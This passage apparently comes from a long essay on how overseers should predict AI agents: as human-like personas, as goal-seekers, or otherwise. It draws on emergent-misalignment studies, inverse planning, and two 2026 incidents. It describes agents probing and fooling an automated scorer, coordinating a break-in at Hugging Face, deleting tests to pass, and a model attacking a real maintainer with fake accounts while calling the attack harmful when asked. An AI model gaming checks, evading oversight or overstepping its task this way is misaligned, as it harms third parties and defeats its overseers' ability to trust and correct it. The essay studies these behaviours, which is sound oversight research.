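The router is the most difficult of these for someone who watches for signs of bad character. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would be truthful in saying he doesn't know. The user gets the same false impression either way, but in the second case the simulated character isn't being dishonest.

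One experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, Claude would solve a probability problem, and if it landed tails, Claude would help poison a city's water supply. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In a larger set of such tests, the pre-trained version of the same model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over to the other characters. The researchers don't think the experiment settles the matter.

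More reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results, could also weaken the link to human characters. Marks and colleagues accept this, but their impression is that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. A participant in the online discussion *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* is less hopeful and argues that simulating a clever character was the easiest way to get a capable system only until about GPT-4.5. Reasoning models have since done better with fewer parameters.

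### Explained afterwards or predicted in advance

Most of the successes that Marks and colleagues list in their 2026 post were already known when they wrote it. Emergent misalignment, the archaic bird result and inoculation prompting all date from 2025, although the general idea that language models simulate characters is several years older.

A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues argued that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code mean well and don't know any better, the commenter said, so if the models had stayed friendly, someone could have claimed that they had correctly inferred a careless programmer. A co-author replied that the training examples don't look careless. In each one the assistant fills in a few lines and adds a vulnerability for no apparent reason, and he estimated that about a sixth include an unrequested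 command that gives every user full access to a file. He also argued that only the increase in malicious behaviour matters, not how rare malicious programmers are to begin with.

By Bayes' rule, the author is right that malice can become more likely even if it is rare. But the critic is also right that each flawed example makes carelessness more likely too. Whether malice overtakes carelessness depends on how the network interprets the examples, which nobody had written down beforehand. The author conceded that he wouldn't have treated the absence of emergent misalignment as strong evidence against the theory, which limits how much its presence can support the theory. The critic in turn found the bird experiment harder to explain away.

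The closest thing to an advance prediction concerns stories about AI. Marks and colleagues recommend adding accounts of admirable AI systems to the training text to give the Assistant better role models. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that more descriptions of badly behaved AI in pre-training made the assistant behave worse, and more descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. One of the Marks group commented that the original draft of their post was complete before that paper came out. Still, a draft is not a public forecast, and the much simpler theory that models imitate their training text would predict the same result.

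The post makes at least one prediction worth testing. A developer who wants an assistant to keep its system prompt confidential could train it to deny having the information or to say that it can't share it. Marks and colleagues expect that training the assistant to deny having the information would make it more willing to lie in general. They offer this as advice to developers and report no experiment.

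Anthropic, Claude's developer, also has an interest in the answer. It tries to make Claude safe partly by writing a "constitution" that describes the character it wants, which is a sensible approach if behaviour follows from character. Some of the evidence also depends on Anthropic's private knowledge, which outsiders can't check. For example, Marks and colleagues write that they know of nothing in Claude's training that would directly encourage it to express emotions. This is less of a concern for the evidence from emergent misalignment, because researchers outside Anthropic produced much of it on other companies' models.

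### Tests from later in 2026

Several groups have since tested how well the idea of a single changed character fits the evidence. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned versions of one model on six different kinds of harmful data and asked each version whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned description, although they also gave many harmful answers.

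A human template gave no reason to expect the medical version to boast and the legal one to deny, though it can fit both patterns, since some villains boast and others deny everything. An overseer who relied on asking these models about their own character would have judged half of the dangerous ones safe.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful training also damages a model's ability to play characters. They had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before the added training, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. Training on insecure code also made its answers in a given role less stable. Secure code caused a good deal of instability too, so not all of the damage came from the harmful content. Still,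 an overseer who expected the model to act like a coherent villain would have been surprised by how erratic it was.

Two findings also cast doubt on the benign explanation of inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues retested the models trained to write insecure code in response to legitimate requests. GPT-4.1 still behaved well on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt resembled its training. GPT-4o barely showed the effect. Nadaf found no sign of the original contrast in his smaller model, where the versions trained on legitimate requests gave slightly more misaligned answers than the others.

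Some of the triggers make little sense for a human character. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an inoculation prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without the prompt, but nearly always did with it. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often had the same effect, though this varied a lot between training runs. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also reports that negating an inoculation prompt often fails to prevent misaligned behaviour. These results don't contradict the persona selection model, which allows context to change the Assistant, but a person who reasons about character would expect the meaning of an instruction to matter more than its wording.

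Dubiński and colleagues describe a case closer to the engineer's. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in normal conversation. When a system prompt told it to fill in a code template, the rate was 25%. An engineer who judged this model by chatting with it would think well of its character, and would then use it for coding work, where it was much more likely to give misaligned answers.

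It is also possible to predict how far bad behaviour will spread without thinking about character. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice in one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in others. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

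Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 31% becomes about −0.5. The researchers estimate α and β from models they have already tested. If α were −1 and β were 0.5, for example, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs about 31% of the time. For that pair of subjects, a single line accounted for 97% of the variation across all five models. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were less accurate, especially for unsafe advice.

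Mukherjee and colleagues also found that unsafe behaviour spread less when they trained only the last three layers of a network than when they trained only the first three. The examples were the same in both cases, so they implied the same things about the Assistant's character. The persona selection model may explain why bad behaviour spreads at all, but by itself it doesn't explain this difference. The fitted line is also limited, because someone has to measure similar models first. An engineer who starts using a new agent without access to its training data doesn't have the values the formula requires.

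## The case for attributing goals to AI without assuming they are human goals

An engineer who can't see how an agent was trained can still ask what it appears to be trying to do. On the third view, this question is useful as long as the answer doesn't have to be something a person would want. Daniel Dennett developed the idea using the example of a chess computer.

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways an opponent could try to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the opponent would use the laws of physics to trace each electrical signal through the machine. This would work in principle, but the calculation would be far too long to carry out, and people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in. From the design stance, the opponent would follow the program's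 instructions and assume that every part works as designed. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to do this.

That leaves the intentional stance. The opponent works out the most rational move, given the goal of winning, the rules of chess and the information the computer has, and expects the computer to make it.

This does not require any view about the computer's psychology. Dennett points out that the opponent does the same calculation and gets the same answer whether the terms used are "beliefs and desires" or "information and goal specifications". He also imagines explorers on a distant planet whose inhabitants are utterly unlike people. If natural selection shaped these creatures, the explorers could work out what feeds and endangers them and predict much of their behaviour, without supposing that they share any human hopes, pleasures or foibles.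 Dennett calls this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", because it carries over only the ideas of rationality, perception and action. A chess player who expected the computer to tire, or to feel reluctant to give up its queen, would be assuming human traits beyond these.

Dennett also thought such predictions "very precarious". They fail when the predictor misjudges the system's goals or information, when several moves are equally good, or when the system has a design flaw. They also fail when the predictor is worse at the task than the system. Someone who plays a modern chess program can be almost certain it will win but can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does.

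An overseer can often predict what an AI agent will achieve without knowing how. For example, an engineer may correctly predict that all the tests will pass by morning without knowing whether the agent will repair the code or delete the tests.

### Expecting an optimizer to choose what a person would

People tend to fill this gap with methods they would accept themselves. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, illustrates this habit with biologists who believed, before 1966, that predators would limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. The biologist Michael Wade later created laboratory conditions that did favour restraint, by repeatedly selecting the insect populations with the fewest adults. The adults ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than breeding less.

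Yudkowsky's explanation is that a brain searches for solutions roughly in order of its own preferences. Someone whose tribe is running out of food may think of limiting each couple to one child. They won't think of having as many children as possible and eating the neighbours' daughters, because an efficient brain doesn't spend time on options it would reject. Natural selection doesn't search in that order, but when the biologists asked how evolution would keep a population small, they assumed that the answers a decent person would think of were the only ones.

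He adds that people who make this mistake rarely give up the conclusion when told that an AI won't necessarily work as they do. Instead, they look for a reason why any AI would have to reach the same answer, a pattern he sums up as "optimism in, optimism out".

Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with attributing goals to AI. An engineer who thinks "the agent is trying to get the tests to pass" may well be right. The mistake is to conclude that the agent will therefore fix the code, which is only the first method a conscientious programmer would consider. A more careful engineer would list every way to get a passing result, including those a conscientious programmer would reject, and ask which of them the agent's training would have discouraged.

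The essay relies on one historical episode, and a commenter complained that Yudkowsky was predicting the theory's downfall after the fact. Evolution is also an extreme case, whereas a language model that plays a human-like persona may consider options in a fairly human order. Another commenter objected that people short of resources have often enslaved their neighbours, and that the biologists had therefore imagined nice people rather than people in general. Yudkowsky replied that anthropomorphism "can just as easily be 1st-World-o-morphism and usually is". If so, much of what looks like anthropomorphic projection is self-projection, and an overseer could make better predictions just by remembering how other people behave.

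Some predictions that make AI sound human, such as that it will try to avoid being shut down, don't depend on it having human motives. *The Selfish Machine* recounts an argument by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun that AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so there is no reason to expect them to develop a human-like drive for dominance. The usual reply is "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals give a planner the same reasons to stay in operation and acquire resources. In the comments on his essay, Yudkowsky gives the example of two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants cheesecakes. Both would want to survive, even if neither feared death. But the argument only applies to a system that plans far enough ahead to see that shutdown would interfere with its goal, so an overseer can't assume it applies to every agent that seems to have a goal.

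### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, turn the intentional stance into a calculation. Planning starts with a goal and produces actions. Inverse planning starts with the actions and uses Bayes' rule to work out which goals probably produced them:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". All three terms also depend on the surroundings. P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer assigned to the goal before seeing any actions. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that something with that goal would take these actions. To calculate the likelihood, the observer has to assume that the agent is rational in some way. Baker and colleagues assume that an agent usually takes the shortest route to its goal but sometimes strays.

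They tested whether people reason like this by showing 16 participants dots moving through simple mazes and telling them that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for a point marked A, B or C. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a short cut to B. When the alien walked around the wall instead, participants gave B a lower probability, consistent with the formula. A version of the model in which aliens occasionally change their minds had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' average ratings. A crude rule, that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards, did almost as well, at 0.96, because the two give similar results for most paths.

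A third experiment, with 23 participants, was closer to what overseers do. Participants watched an alien reach its goal from several starting points, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. If it had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through the same spot, they expected it to do so again. The predictions of a model that allowed for such intermediate goals correlated with their answers at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for the crude rule.

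These correlations measure how well the model matches people's judgments, not whether those judgments were accurate. The researchers also gave participants most of the information that an overseer would find hard to get. They told participants that the aliens had goals, and in the first experiment they marked the possible goals with letters.

The human template can enter the calculation through the prior or through the assumed rationality. To see how much the prior can matter, suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test, and two overseers, X and Y, consider three explanations: the agent wants to deceive its user, it is doing what raised its scores in training, or it misread the task. They agree that the agent would delete the test with probability 0.5 under each of the first two explanations and 0.1 under the third. They also agree on how likely the agent would be to hide a deletion in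 an ungraded task under each explanation. But X thinks of the agent as a person and finds deceit the most natural explanation, while Y thinks mainly about training.

| Explanation | X before | X after | Y before | Y after | Chance of hiding a deletion in an ungraded task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to deceive | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| Does what raised scores | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.2 |
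| Misread the task | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Multiplying 0.6 by 0.5 gives X's figure for deceit, 0.30. The same step gives 0.10 for scores and 0.02 for misreading. The three figures total 0.42, and 0.30 divided by 0.42 is about 0.71.

To predict what the agent will do next, each overseer multiplies the probability of each explanation by the chance of hiding if that explanation is true, then adds the results. For X this is 0.71 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 70%. For Y it is about 28%, even though both overseers have seen the same evidence and reasoned without error.

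Watching the agent delete more tests would hardly help, because deceit and score-seeking make a deletion equally likely. Further deletions would only rule out the misreading. After a hundred deletions, X would still predict about 72% and Y about 29%. X and Y need a situation in which the explanations predict different behavior, such as the ungraded task. If the agent deletes a test there and reports it openly, X's prediction for the next such task falls to 35% and Y's to 21%.

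Assumptions about rationality can change the result just as much. Suppose X decides that a deceiver would plan as carefully as a human fraudster and would rarely delete a test where the user could notice. If X lowers the likelihood of such a deletion by a deceiver from 0.5 to 0.1 and keeps the same priors, the prediction falls from 70% to 42%.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle the goal

A chess program that loses every game may have the goal of winning and play very badly, or have the goal of losing and play very well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this kind of ambiguity affects all behaviour. Their paper concerns machines that infer human preferences, but the same mathematics applies when people infer a machine's goals.

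"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) splits an agent into a reward function, which scores actions by how much the agent wants them, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. The paper starts from the result that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the behaviour in question.

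Scientists usually deal with such far-fetched explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function together, and show that it doesn't help. Several absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner just produces the behaviour.
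- The agent wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, and does it.
- The agent wants to avoid exactly what it does, and its planner always picks the worst option.

Each of these explanations adds only a few lines to a description of the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because anyone with the planner and the reward function can work out the behaviour. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation also adds very little length, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent that wants something from one that wants the opposite and always errs.

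The proof holds only for reasonable programming languages, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer happens to be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations of human behaviour are longer than absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to include facts about human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

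To repair the inference, an observer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The shortest-route assumption in the maze experiments is one example. It works well if an agent's mistakes are random, but if they are systematic, the observer may conclude that the agent wanted the bad result.

Looking inside an agent can also help identify its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand, calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may think from his confidence that his hand is even better and want to flatter him by letting him win. She would call in either case. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether it estimates its chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, or from Bob's manner and calls when the chance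 is low. But this only works if the part labelled as the chance of winning really represents that, and Drew McDermott warned programmers not to take this for granted.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about what someone else wants, and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. This is a problem for overseers because those assumptions are presumably suited to people, so an overseer who applies them to an AI is again modeling it on humans, perhaps without noticing.

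The theorem is less damaging to prediction than it first appears, because it assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Such an observer could predict everything the agent does without mentioning goals. Real overseers have seen the agent in only a few situations and use its apparent goal to guess what it will do in others, where explanations that fit its past behavior equally well start to give different predictions.

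Even knowing an AI's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an AI whose goal the observer knows exactly. The AI chooses between two treatments to make as many patients healthy as possible, and it has correctly learned how well each one works in its training environment. Patients come in five equally common types that nobody can tell apart. Two types have blood pressure at a certain level. Treatment 1 works for both of these types, and treatment 0 works for only one.

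A hospital then uses the AI for patients who take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. The training data doesn't show how the other three types respond under this condition, so the AI's choice depends on what it assumes about them. Two different sets of assumptions could fit the training data equally well. Under the first, treatment 1 would work for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%, so the AI would choose treatment 1. Under the second, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so it would choose treatment 0. An observer who has only watched the AI work can't tell which treatment it will choose.

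Bellot and colleagues calculate when an observer can rule out in advance at least one decision an AI might make under a new condition. This is easier if the condition was common in training or if the AI has learned how its decisions work out in several environments. If the AI learns only that something has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out anything. These are worst-case results, which allow for every set of assumptions that fits the data, however odd. An overseer with good background knowledge can treat some of those assumptions as unlikely and will often predict correctly, but without a guarantee.

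### Testing a goal against a mechanical description

An overseer can also ask whether mentioning a goal is useful at all. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve, but Newton's laws do. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, is at the other extreme. It includes a network that can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot of its behavior. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it starts heating when the room is too cold" and "it tries to keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple.

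Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use these examples to introduce a statistical test. They compare two families of explanation. A "device" responds to its inputs by fixed rules, and an "agent" acts to achieve some goal. Starting from even odds, the probability that a system is an agent is:

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the average probability that the goal-based explanations gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the average for the mechanical ones.

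They tried the test on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent explanation was that the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons, with some allowance for mistakes. Each device explanation was a rule for choosing the next step based on the last step and whatever was directly ahead.

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
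|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

In one run the triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed to reach the balloon. It still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions would probably not have led it there. An overseer should therefore hesitate to conclude that a clumsy agent has no goal. In another run the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. A rule about turning explained its path better than a desire to avoid walls, which an onlooker might attribute to it.

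The test can only find goals that someone has listed. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Treating the triangle as a device explained this better until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, after which treating it as an agent explained it much better. The list never included wanting to avoid walls. Listing the possible goals is easy with four balloons, but a coding agent could have any number of goals, and an overseer who lists only those a person might have will miss the others.

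Orseau and colleagues stress that the answer depends on the observer's background knowledge and describes how useful it is to call something an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) goes further, treating agency as a matter of "as if" and arguing that researchers should study thermostats even if sceptics are right that they aren't true agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) argues that an observer can usually interpret one system as an agent in many different ways, and questions whether agents can in principle be distinguished from everything else. If that is right, an overseer should choose between interpretations by how well they predict the system's behaviour.

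### Goals that fit anything

Critics can object that an ingenious observer will always find a goal that fits. Such an observer could say that an agent wanted to help if it repairs the code, or wanted to look helpful if it deletes the test. Baker and colleagues accept that an infinite number of goals can explain any behaviour, and that a complicated goal can always fit better than a simple one. Similarly, Dennett noticed that when someone does something unexpected, people first suppose that the person didn't hear or was concerned with something else, and only later question whether the person is rational. An overseer who keeps adjusting an AI's supposed beliefs and goals in this way can always explain what it did but will struggle to predict what it will do next.

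A goal vague enough to allow every action can't make any of them likely, because the probabilities it gives to all the possible actions must add up to 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent could respond to a failing test in ten ways. "It wants to do something about the test" gives each response a probability of 10%, while "It wants a passing result with the least effort" gives deleting the test 50%. Each deletion then favours the specific goal by 5 to 1, and three deletions favour it by 125 to 1. If the agent had carefully repaired the code each time, the specific goal would have become less likely relative to the vague one. Observers can also give complicated goals lower priors, so that they accept a goal with many parts only if it explains a pattern that would otherwise be a coincidence.

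This doesn't rule out the absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. "It wants to do exactly what it does" is short and assigns 100% probability to everything the agent has done so far. But nobody can use it to predict the agent's next action without already knowing that action. The reply therefore works only if overseers name the goal and state their probabilities before they see what the agent does. They can then score the predictions like any others.

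One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had done roughly this with a caterpillar in Central Park. It was crawling across a field in a straight line, and when the commenter moved it, it set off in a new straight line. The two lines met at a large tree about 15 feet away. When the commenter put the caterpillar on the far side of the tree, it turned around, crawled up the trunk and burrowed into a crevice. The commenter doubted that it had any intentions and thought it was probably following a chemical from the tree.

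## Where the three views disagree, and how they read two incidents of 2026

People who argue about AI seldom test their views or say what result would change their minds. They disagree about what leads people to attribute human-like qualities to AI, whether the predictions people make as a result are correct, and whether evidence corrects the wrong ones. The table shows what someone holding each view should expect experiments to find.

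| View | What triggers the attribution | How good the predictions are | Whether evidence corrects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human template misleads | Surface cues such as fluent language, even if the system's behaviour stays the same | Worse than predictions from training or past error rates | Slowly, because the cues are still there after each mistake |
| The human template predicts well | Human-like behaviour, so people attribute more to systems that act more like people | Good for what an assistant will attempt, weaker for whether it succeeds | Quickly, because a few examples reveal the character |
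| Goals, but not human ones | Steady pursuit of an outcome, even by a dot in a maze | Good for outcomes, poor for methods that a person would reject | Only when the evidence separates the possible goals |

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, checked the chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory speech and became convinced that it was sentient. Madeline Reinecke, who retells the story on an Oxford ethics blog, argues that seeing minds in chatbots is bound to be common and may be irresistible. LaMDA wrote fluently and also conversed much as a person would, so the story fits the triggers in the first two rows of the table equally well. An experimenter could separate the two triggers by changing only a system's writing style.

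How accurate the human template seems depends a lot on what it is compared with. Ibrahim and Cheng would compare it with reasoning from how a model was trained. Goedecke compares it with the picture of AI as a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together without understanding them. The template could easily be more accurate than the parrot picture and still be less accurate than a table of error rates.

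Experiments on correction are also easy to misread. In the earlier example of a coding agent that deletes tests, a hundred further deletions hardly changed either overseer's prediction, although both reasoned correctly. So if people see more of the same behaviour in an experiment and their predictions don't improve, they aren't necessarily being stubborn.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them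 joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that, by accident, could not be completed in the intended way. They soon found other ways to get the right answers. But they expected an automated scorer to check the record of their work and reject those answers, so much of what they did next was an attempt to learn how the scorer worked or to fool it.

Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Getting access to the scorer or information about it came up in the reasoning of 97. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records of other agents' work for roughly 30. Helping peers or the group came up for 21. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

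As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI never used a scorer that read the records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. An overseer who knew this, and who correctly thought the agents wanted to pass, would have expected them to submit and stop. That prediction would have failed in the way Dennett warned about, because the overseer misjudged what information the agents had.

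*The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) told the story in terms of three "secret AI civilizations" and a "conspiracy". *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (Axios, 2026) quotes other phrases from the essay, including "brave comrades" and "kamikaze watchers". Kate Hurley's article in Nosian Magazine collects the arguments that followed.

Some of this vocabulary has a basis in the records. Agents passed their notes to successors, assigned one another work and set rules for vetoing risky steps. One agent looked at another's inbox, decided the inbox was a useful convention and made one for itself. Even Wijk and colleagues write that agents "expressed great excitement" on finding the messages. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with the research, told Axios that it is extremely hard to discuss the incident without such language.

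The word "conspiracy" suggests that the agents were hiding from people, which goes beyond what the records support. Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to get past automated checks, but only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding human notice. They may have missed some of this reasoning, because an AI model did most of the reading and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. An overseer who took the word literally might watch for lies to staff and neglect the scoring system, which the agents were trying to deceive.

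The phrase "Sacrifice rational", which Axios quotes from one agent's log, also needs context. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent had already seen an answer in a way that it expected the scorer to penalize, but it still doubted that ending its run early for the group's benefit was worthwhile. It agreed only after other agents urged it to, reasoning that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". This meant giving up a good deal of remaining working time, but on a task it thought it would probably fail anyway. Some agents did help others at no benefit to themselves, and Wijk and colleagues noticed none that used the group's work without contributing.

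According to Axios, Seth objected that agents "do what their code tells them to do", as water finds its way down a slope. This comparison suggests that agents will get through any gap they reach, but it gives no reason to expect them to divide up the work, and no programmer wrote instructions for most of what they did. The economist Christian Catalini gave a more specific explanation, that the agents were "solving the problem we repeatedly benchmaxxed them on", meaning the kind of test developers had trained them to score well on. Gizmodo, a technology site, also quotes Catalini as writing that the model "did not want to escape". He rejects the word "want" but still names something the agents were trying to do, which is close to attributing goals to them without human motives. His explanation fits the finding that most of the agents mainly sought information about the scorer.

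Goedecke replies that the human-like picture explains the cooperation without extra assumptions. The examples are agents that sacrificed themselves, agents that did work that helped only the group, a hierarchy of planners and workers, and some agents that argued or refused. Goedecke argues that someone who thinks of agents as ordinary programs needs a new theory for each of these.

However, OpenAI's training might explain most of that list. A researcher pointed out to Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and Patel writes that OpenAI was training the main model to collaborate and to be highly persistent. The investigation couldn't test this explanation because its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training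 runs.

The list also includes both cooperation and refusal, and a picture that fits either one doesn't predict much. One of Goedecke's own comparisons supports a more modest claim. Saying that the chess program Stockfish is "trying to protect its king" explains a move better than saying that it multiplies numbers, but it attributes only a goal to Stockfish, not human feelings or loyalties.

The human-like picture would probably have led an overseer to expect a whistleblower. If 700 people had joined a break-in that many of them recognised as outside their job, one of them would very likely have told someone. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. Some saw no easy way to alert anyone, and one reasoned that it wasn't its task. Another reason may be that about 95% of the agents ran on the same model, so their choices were less independent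 than those of 700 people. Their choices still varied somewhat. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it considered the plan manipulative, though that agent was probably involved in the hacking itself.

The disagreement is partly about blame. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, argues that words like "wanting" bring in assumptions about sentience, and that Patel's account distracts from OpenAI's failures. Goedecke answers this kind of complaint by imagining that OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face. People could blame OpenAI without denying that the interns were human. This logic is sound, but readers of a story about AI civilizations may still give less thought to the company's role, and neither Olson nor Goedecke offers evidence on whether they do.

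### Replaying an attack on a software project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also had an incident that month, which it followed up with experiments. During a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that it caused no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the institute's admission that these choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

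Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute did not yet know to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. If a person had attacked the maintainer because of a similar mistaken belief, learning the truth should have stopped them.

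In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test would stop the model. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, inserted up to 16 pieces of such evidence, and let the model continue. They simulated the responses it received so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

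With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

People often assume that someone who knows an act would hurt a real person, and who calls it wrong when asked, is less likely to do it. That assumption failed for Mythos 5. An overseer who had paused the agent to ask about the attack would often have received the right answer, and would have been wrong to let it continue. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just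 three models, all of them versions of Claude.

A defender of the persona view could answer that people also reason their way to the conclusions they want, as a contestant who badly wanted to win might. Järviniemi and colleagues use a human term, "motivated reasoning", for the models' behaviour. They compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, though a human who uses such an assistant would have the same instructions. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

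This answer doesn't cover all the attacks because, depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In the rest, the model's written reasoning showed no misgivings that it could have argued away.

Marks and colleagues also allow that the situation can change which character a model plays. A direct question might bring out the careful Assistant, while a long hacking contest might bring out a competitor who treats everything as part of the game. The model that behaved well in chat but badly when filling in a code template showed a similar split. This makes the persona view less useful to an overseer, because the character that answers the overseer's questions may not be the one that does the work.

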